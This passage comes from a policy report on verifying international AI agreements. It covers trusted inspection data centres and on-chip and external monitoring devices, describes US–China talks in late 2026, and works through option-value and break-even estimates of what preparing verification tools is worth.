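Inspectors sometimes need to analyse a developer's secret code, data or models. Yonadav Shavit, an early researcher on AI verification, proposed doing this on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. In principle, a developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, but Ansari reports that Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs.

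Baker and colleagues describe how to divide control of such a cluster so that neither side has to rely on the other's word. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The inspected side controls the room around them to protect its secrets. It blocks radio signals with a metal enclosure, limits how much data can leave and searches staff on the way out.

The facility can be fairly small. If inspectors repeat one-thousandth of the work done by a million H100s, they need about 1,000 H100s working at the same rate. They may also need other types of chip, because a training run done on Huawei's chips may not give quite the same result when repeated on Nvidia's.

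Back doors are a problem here too, because inspectors who use the rival's chips to check the rival's work could get false results. Baker and colleagues suggest converting some of the code to run on the inspectors' own chips and comparing the answers. Inspectors could also imitate the rival's chip in software, but one interviewee estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, repeating one hour of work on the same amount of hardware would take almost 14 months.

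Scher and Thiergart warn that it is unclear what would give both sides confidence in the hardware, because many companies contribute to an AI chip. Nvidia designs it, TSMC makes it and others supply the memory. They think several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips themselves are insecure. This is plausible for preventing the theft of secrets, since a back door is much less useful to a spy if no signal can leave the room. It is less convincing for preventing false results, because a chip that can detect the work it is meant to misreport needs no outside signal.

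A neutral country could host the centre, but its government could then close the building or seize the equipment. Two centres in different countries would reduce this risk and let inspectors compare results, though both sides would have more to guard.

The parties could begin with a limited task. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if trusted hardware is scarce, states could use it only to test finished models, without checking how developers trained them. A mutually trusted data centre could start in the same way, perhaps with models that are already public. These tests would not cover models that a state kept secret, but both sides would gain experience of running the centre together.

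### The American and Chinese position in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to any verification measures. After their September summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

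Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Xi Jinping and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

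War on the Rocks (2026) describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, and notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. The closest precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind.

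Neither government is well prepared to supply the other with information. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides them among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

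The chip dispute makes joint engineering harder. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. Chinese officials will probably suspect that any American monitoring device is another export control. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing is a more promising place to start, because the two sides could run the same test on a public model and compare results without revealing secrets.

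### What one country should build alone

A government can start now on building a verification mechanism alone if only its own officials will use the results. If a rival state must also rely on them, the government should leave the final version until the two states can design it together.

| Work | Alone or jointly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research on what AI work looks like from outside | Alone, with results published | A rival can repeat the experiments |
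| Prototypes | Alone | They show what works, and the builder can discard them |
| A national compute register | Alone | It is useful at home and gives later inspectors a starting point |
| Attacks on proposed devices | Alone, then jointly | Each side trusts its own testers most |
| Final specification and mass production | Jointly | A rival may reject anything it did not help design |
| A mutually trusted data centre | Jointly | Each side must control part of its security |

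A rival state may never join, however long a government waits. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments make room in the meantime for academics and civil society groups to discuss verification across borders. The seismologists of 1986 showed that private scientists can do more than talk. An American university and a Chinese one could build a power meter together from old, unrestricted chips and publish everything, though they would still need lawyers to check the export rules.

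Joint work teaches a rival how to defeat the device, which is a real drawback, and some officials will object to it for that reason. But a state with the device in its own data centres will be able to study it anyway, so a treaty can't rely on keeping the design secret.

Work that one state does alone will save time later only if a rival can check it. Engineers should therefore keep complete design files, record failed tests and avoid parts that only one country can make. Suppose a device needs a year of research, a year of design and a year of manufacture. A government that does the research early and shares it can cut the wait from three years to two. Completing the design alone saves another year only if the rival accepts that design. If the rival insists on redoing it, the wait is still two years, and any devices the government has already made may be useless for the treaty.

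## Deciding how much to spend before the need is certain

A government that develops inspection methods early has to decide how much to spend on them before it knows whether it will ever sign a treaty that uses them. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, beginning with whether to build on wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development with uncertain future costs and benefits. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that if planners will learn more later, waiting has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, because it keeps the choice open. This is called option value.

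Suppose planners could dam a valley. In ten years the dam will be worth $60 million. The wild valley will be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances, and by then the planners will know which. On average the wild valley is worth $50 million, so the dam looks better. But planners who wait can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth $100 million and build the dam if it doesn't, which gives them $80 million on average. The option value is therefore $20 million, and they should build now only if the dam would earn at least that much more than the wild valley in the meantime. In general:

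**Option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])**

E means the average over all possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because someone who knows the outcome can always do at least as well as someone who has to choose based on averages.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that might build a factory, for example, can wait to see whether prices rise. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) proved that the two theories are formally equivalent and pointed out that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. A government that postpones all work on verification will still learn more about how dangerous AI is, but it won't learn whether a network tap can withstand an attack.

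### Irreversible steps on both sides

Option value seems to favour delay only if waiting keeps the choice open. Waiting is partly irreversible, because chips sold without monitoring features stay in use for years. Acting is also partly irreversible, because a government can't recover money spent on a failed device, and a later government may refuse to give up the surveillance powers that came with a successful one.

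Climate policy has the same structure. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that there is a reason to wait, because a power company can't get back the money it spends on cleaner equipment, but also a reason to act, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, frames this as a choice between emitting less today and investing less in equipment that may prove useless.

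Theory doesn't determine which consideration is stronger. In Kolstad's earlier model, which Pindyck summarises, faster learning justifies lower initial emissions if the equipment involves no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty could justify either higher or lower initial emissions.

Pindyck's model shows how large the effect can be. Without uncertainty, society should adopt a policy as soon as the benefit of preventing harm exceeds the policy's cost. With uncertainty, the benefit has to be at least γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ depends on the interest rate and on how much estimates of the harm fluctuate. If the interest rate is 4% and the estimates have no trend but typically move by 20% a year, γ is 2, so the benefit has to be at least twice the cost.

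Applying that factor directly to AI verification would be a mistake. Pindyck assumes that society can adopt the policy later at the same price, but a government that waits may no longer have time to build what it needs. Whether to wait also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Saphores and Carr found that when uncertainty about the environment is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately.

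In climate economics, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility. A verification programme that expires unless renewed has the same advantage, and it limits surveillance powers as well as cost.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule can show which assumptions matter most. Preparation is worth its cost if:

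**p × q × V > C + H**

- *p* is the chance that governments will want a limit.
- *q* is the chance that the tools will still fit the limit when they do.
- *V* is the value lost if the tools are missing.
- *C* is the cost of preparing.
- *H* is the expected harm from misuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *q* is 50%, *C* is $300 million and *H* is $200 million. The tools then have a 5% chance of being useful, so *V* must exceed $500 million divided by 0.05, which is $10 billion. The table changes one input at a time.

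| Input | Lower value | V must exceed | Higher value | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* (10%) | 2% | $50 billion | 30% | $3.3 billion |
| *q* (50%) | 10% | $50 billion | 80% | $6.3 billion |
| *C* ($300 million) | $100 million | $6 billion | $2 billion | $44 billion |
| *H* ($200 million) | $20 million | $6.4 billion | $2 billion | $46 billion |

Ten billion dollars is a large sum, but small compared with the value of the world's AI chips. At $30,000 each, 15 million H100-equivalents would cost $450 billion, or $75 billion a year over a six-year service life. If governments that couldn't monitor chips agreed to switch them all off instead, the idle hardware alone would cost $10 billion in about seven weeks. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, consider this a real possibility. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they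 warn that without better verification, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

*V* should include only the value the tools add. Whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence would make some limits possible anyway, so setting *V* at the full value of preventing a catastrophe overstates it. Very large values also make the rule useless. If *V* is $10 trillion, preparation passes even when *p* is 0.01%, and so do many competing projects. Critics can inflate *H* in the same way by imagining a government that uses the system to hold on to power permanently.

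The value of *q* should be the chance that the tools fit, given that governments want a limit. Whether the tools fit and whether governments want a limit are probably connected, because a sudden leap in AI technology could both alarm governments and make their tools obsolete. If so, *q* would be lower than an estimate based on a general forecast of the technology.

Money spent now also can't earn interest. If governments would need the tools in ten years and the interest rate is 4%, *V* must be at least $14.8 billion by then to justify the same spending now.

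### Now or next year

The break-even rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but a government can also start next year. If it waits, the tools will be ready a year later, and it loses *V* if governments want a limit during that extra year. But it also earns a year's interest on the money and may learn that the project is pointless before paying for it.

Suppose the 10% chance of wanting a limit is spread evenly over ten years, or about 1% a year. With *q* at 50% and *V* at $10 billion, the expected loss from a year's delay is $50 million. If the interest rate is 4%, and there is a 10% chance that the year's news would lead the government to cancel the project, the delay saves about 14% of the $500 million in cost and harm, or $70 million. Waiting is therefore better, even though the project breaks even under the simple rule. Option value raises the *V* above which the government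 should start now from $10 billion to $14 billion.

This argument for waiting is weaker if most of the useful information comes from doing the work, or if governments expect a crisis soon. With a 3% chance of wanting a limit in the critical year, instead of 1%, the government should start now if *V* exceeds about $4.7 billion.

### Paying in stages

A government can run a pilot before deciding whether to fund the whole programme. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies should adopt AI while the technology is improving, and compares immediate deployment, a pilot and waiting. A company that runs a pilot can learn things about its own operations that it could not learn by waiting, and can still decide against full deployment.

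The $300 million in the example might consist of $30 million for research, $70 million for a pilot and $200 million for mass installation. Suppose all the expected harm comes from installation, there is a 30% chance that research shows the tools won't fit, and the pilot reveals any remaining failures, bringing the total chance of failure to 50%.

A government that stops after a failure always pays for the research, has a 70% chance of paying for the pilot, and a 50% chance of paying for the installation and bearing the harm. Its expected total is 30 + 0.7 × 70 + 0.5 × 400, or $279 million.

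It could also finish the pilot and then wait to install anything until governments want a limit. This saves more money, but may leave too little time for installation. If there is enough time in half of the cases, the chance that the tools will be useful falls from 5% to 2.5%.

| Plan | Expected cost and harm | Chance the tools are useful | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to everything now | $500 million | 5% | $10 billion |
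| Test, then install if the tests succeed | $279 million | 5% | $5.6 billion |
| Test, then wait for a decision to install | $89 million | 2.5% | $3.6 billion |

On these figures, a government should do nothing if *V* is below $3.6 billion. Between $3.6 billion and $7.6 billion, it should complete the research and pilot, then wait. Above $7.6 billion, it should install the tools as soon as the tests succeed, because the extra readiness is worth more than it costs. So people who disagree about mass installation can still agree on research and pilots under a wide range of assumptions.

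Staging helps only if the government can actually stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series of decisions isn't automatically an option. The possible loss must be limited, and the decision-maker must still have a real choice later. A verification programme could fail both conditions if its staff lobbied for the next stage, or if officials treated the money already spent as a reason to continue. Funders should therefore write down before the pilot which results would end it, and let someone outside the programme judge the results.

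Prizes are another way to limit losses, because the funder pays only for success. Fist and colleagues cite the ZPrize competitions, which paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average improvements ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, apart from one of 150-fold. Such methods still slow AI computing too much for practical use, but the contests show that a modest sum can produce rapid progress on a well-defined problem. A prize is less suitable for a device that has to resist a hostile state, because the judges can't easily tell whether it can.

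### How the tools could become obsolete

The value of *q* depends mainly on four changes in AI. If each had a 15% chance of making a tool useless, and the chances were independent, *q* would be 0.85^4, or about 52%. So someone who considers each change unlikely could still reasonably arrive at the 50% in the example.

The most familiar threat is better algorithms. Fist and colleagues say that training efficiency may be improving tenfold a year or more, counting gains from better data and from changes made after the main training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, then after three years about 100 H100s could train an equally capable model in a month. At threefold a year, it would still take about 3,700. On the faster estimate, a model that once needed a huge data centre would soon need too few chips for Baker and colleagues'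 methods, which cover only large operations.

This matters most if the agreement is meant to stop a fixed level of capability from spreading, and less if it covers only what the leading developers do next. A limit could also slow algorithmic progress by an unknown amount, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. They have little reason to do so while large runs are legal, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade a ban would, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Distributed training also makes remote monitoring harder. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise AI workloads was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model when operators cooperated, but is less accurate when developers split training between cloud companies.

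One response is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit the sites.

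That solution and inference-only chips both rely on the assumption that training is dangerous and inference is harmless. This assumption is becoming weaker. Models can perform better by using more computing power to answer a question, which a cap on training doesn't restrict. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, which means much of this training resembles inference. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover inference and later stages of training. Inspectors would then need to know which model a chip is running, which is harder than recognising a large training run.

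Training still matters despite the shift. Fist and colleagues say that leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers.

Tools designed for today's chips could also fail on new kinds of chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends flexible mechanisms because developers use different chips and connect them in different ways. A network tap built for one company's servers might need entirely new hardware to work with another's. MIRI says that most ordinary processors aren't powerful enough to need monitoring at present, but that governments will eventually have to change the definition of an AI chip as algorithms improve.

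*q* varies between preparations. It is higher for trained inspectors, or for a register whose threshold officials can lower, than for a million devices designed for one type of server. The devices are also the most expensive purchase.

### Heim's caution about chips

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has supported work on verification while warning about its limits. In an interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he discussed the weaknesses of targeting compute and the effects of specialised chips. He also co-wrote the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, which describes security features inside chips as promising but not yet secure enough.

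The paper also points out that inspectors could verify a rule perfectly without making anyone safer. For example, they might prove that a developer used less computing than the limit to train a model, when the amount of computing was a poor measure of the danger. This possibility lowers *q* even if chips and algorithms never change, and better hardware can't fix it.

Supporters of on-chip mechanisms have two good replies. Heim and his co-authors found plausible ways to address every practical problem they identified, and they would combine chip features with external devices and human sources so that the whole system needn't fail if one part does. Ansari argues that, as with nuclear seals, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if chips can't be made tamper-proof.

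The second reply works well for a declared data centre, where inspectors can examine the hardware later, but not for a smuggled chip that no inspector will ever see. Heim's caution is therefore a strong argument against paying to install an untested chip feature on a mass scale, but it supports spending on research and on attempts to break prototypes.

### What people have spent so far

Spending on verification has been far below the $300 million in the example. In 2024, a grant round awarded about $4.1 million for research on FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the funders as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, entrepreneur Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The fund's *Application Announcement*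 (2024) asked for work on chips used in large-scale training, so some results may need adapting if inference becomes more important.

Another call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, gave priority to designs that verify or enforce rules locally or without central control. Such designs could reduce *H* as well as *C*, because a device that never sends data to a central authority is harder to misuse for surveillance.

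Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide were working on AI verification by 2026, and they call even that optimistic. If each cost $300,000 a year including equipment, the whole field would cost about $15 million a year. By comparison, the Vela programme's seismology work began with about $10 million in its first year, which would be more than $100 million today.

Most larger programmes are still proposals. Fist and colleagues want a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to run test facilities, offer prizes and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. They also want DARPA and the National Science Foundation to start programmes. The foundation has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a scheme for independent research organisations, so it could fund verification from that without asking Congress for more, though verification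 would have to compete with every other subject.

### What the work might cost

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The programme would build a mature prototype of a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure and show that it works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product.

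That budget may depend on companies donating equipment. Fist and colleagues say that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack of connected chips can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes can cost tens of millions. The entire 2024 FlexHEG funding round would have bought one such rack, with about $1 million left over.

The closest published figures for the cost of a pilot data centre come from a RAND estimate quoted by Fist and colleagues. RAND estimated $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure inference centre and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover security against theft rather than verification.

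The cost per chip is much less certain. Monitoring circuits would take up little of a chip's area, but Ansari notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through a secure processor would affect performance. A 1% slowdown across $450 billion worth of chips would lose $4.5 billion worth of computing power, or 15 times the whole budget in the example.

External devices could also cost far more than the example allows. A $200 million installation budget spread over nearly 1.9 million servers would leave about $105 for each, including labour. At $1,000 each, installation would cost $1.9 billion. Under the staged plans above, installing devices before governments want a limit would then make sense only if *V* exceeded about $40 billion, instead of $7.6 billion. Testing first and waiting to install would still be worthwhile if *V* exceeded about $5.3 billion.

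The more the devices cost, the stronger the case for research and pilots over immediate installation. Governments could also start with the largest sites, or use one device for many servers, though a shared device would be a more attractive target for anyone trying to cheat.

### Uses that pay without a treaty

Some of this technology would be useful even if governments never wanted a limit. If *B* is the value of these other uses, the rule becomes *p* × *q* × *V* + *B* > *C* + *H*. In the original example, a *B* of $200 million would lower the required *V* from $10 billion to $6 billion. If *B* were more than $500 million, the work would be worth doing without any treaty.

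IFP describes several such uses. The same hardware could protect model weights from theft, detect sabotage of a training run, and let a developer prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. Customers could also check that they were getting the model they had paid for. IFP compares this to the odometer, which helped the used-car market by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled.

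Verification could also help with export control. Baker and colleagues suggest that if officials could verify how foreign buyers used their chips, the United States might be able to replace some countrywide bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could earn more. Fist and colleagues imagine AI companies using verification to prove to one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of their training, a precaution that might be too costly for one company to take alone.

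Some companies already pay for these uses, but IFP argues that companies will invest too little because much of the benefit goes to the public and no single company has all the necessary skills. This is plausible for tests that reassure the public, but less so for theft protection, since a company bears much of the loss if someone steals its model. Governments should therefore avoid counting benefits in *B* that companies would have paid for anyway.

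### Whether those uses distort the design

A device that someone pays for now will be designed for that customer's needs, so a tool good enough to catch smugglers may not be good enough to verify a treaty. MIRI notes a similar difference between domestic rules and treaties, because companies are usually less willing than rival states to break the law.

Theft protection can conflict with verification, because a data centre's owner wants to keep outsiders from learning anything about its work and inspectors need to learn something about it. Fist and colleagues warn that some verification equipment gives hackers and disloyal staff more ways to attack, so they propose separate pilot data centres for verification and for the highest level of security. If a government funded only the high-security pilot, the protection it developed could make inspection harder.

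Commercial and export uses can also make a device less acceptable to a rival. IFP wants exporters to be able to keep detailed control over how foreign customers use chips and models. Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse a device with that function, even if it were switched off in the treaty version. Fist and colleagues accept that American government involvement may reduce other countries' confidence in the technology, but they think speed probably matters more. Putting speed first is reasonable for prototypes, but riskier once companies have installed a product in a million servers.

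Shared funding best suits components that every version needs, such as circuits that prove which software a chip is running, or seals that reveal tampering. Companies and export agencies can pay for these, leaving a verification budget to cover what they have no reason to fund, such as designs that a rival can inspect and test attacks by teams with a state's resources. Before counting an export or security project as preparation for a treaty, a funder should ask the project's engineers which parts they would have to remove or redesign before a rival would accept it, and subtract the cost of those changes from *B*.
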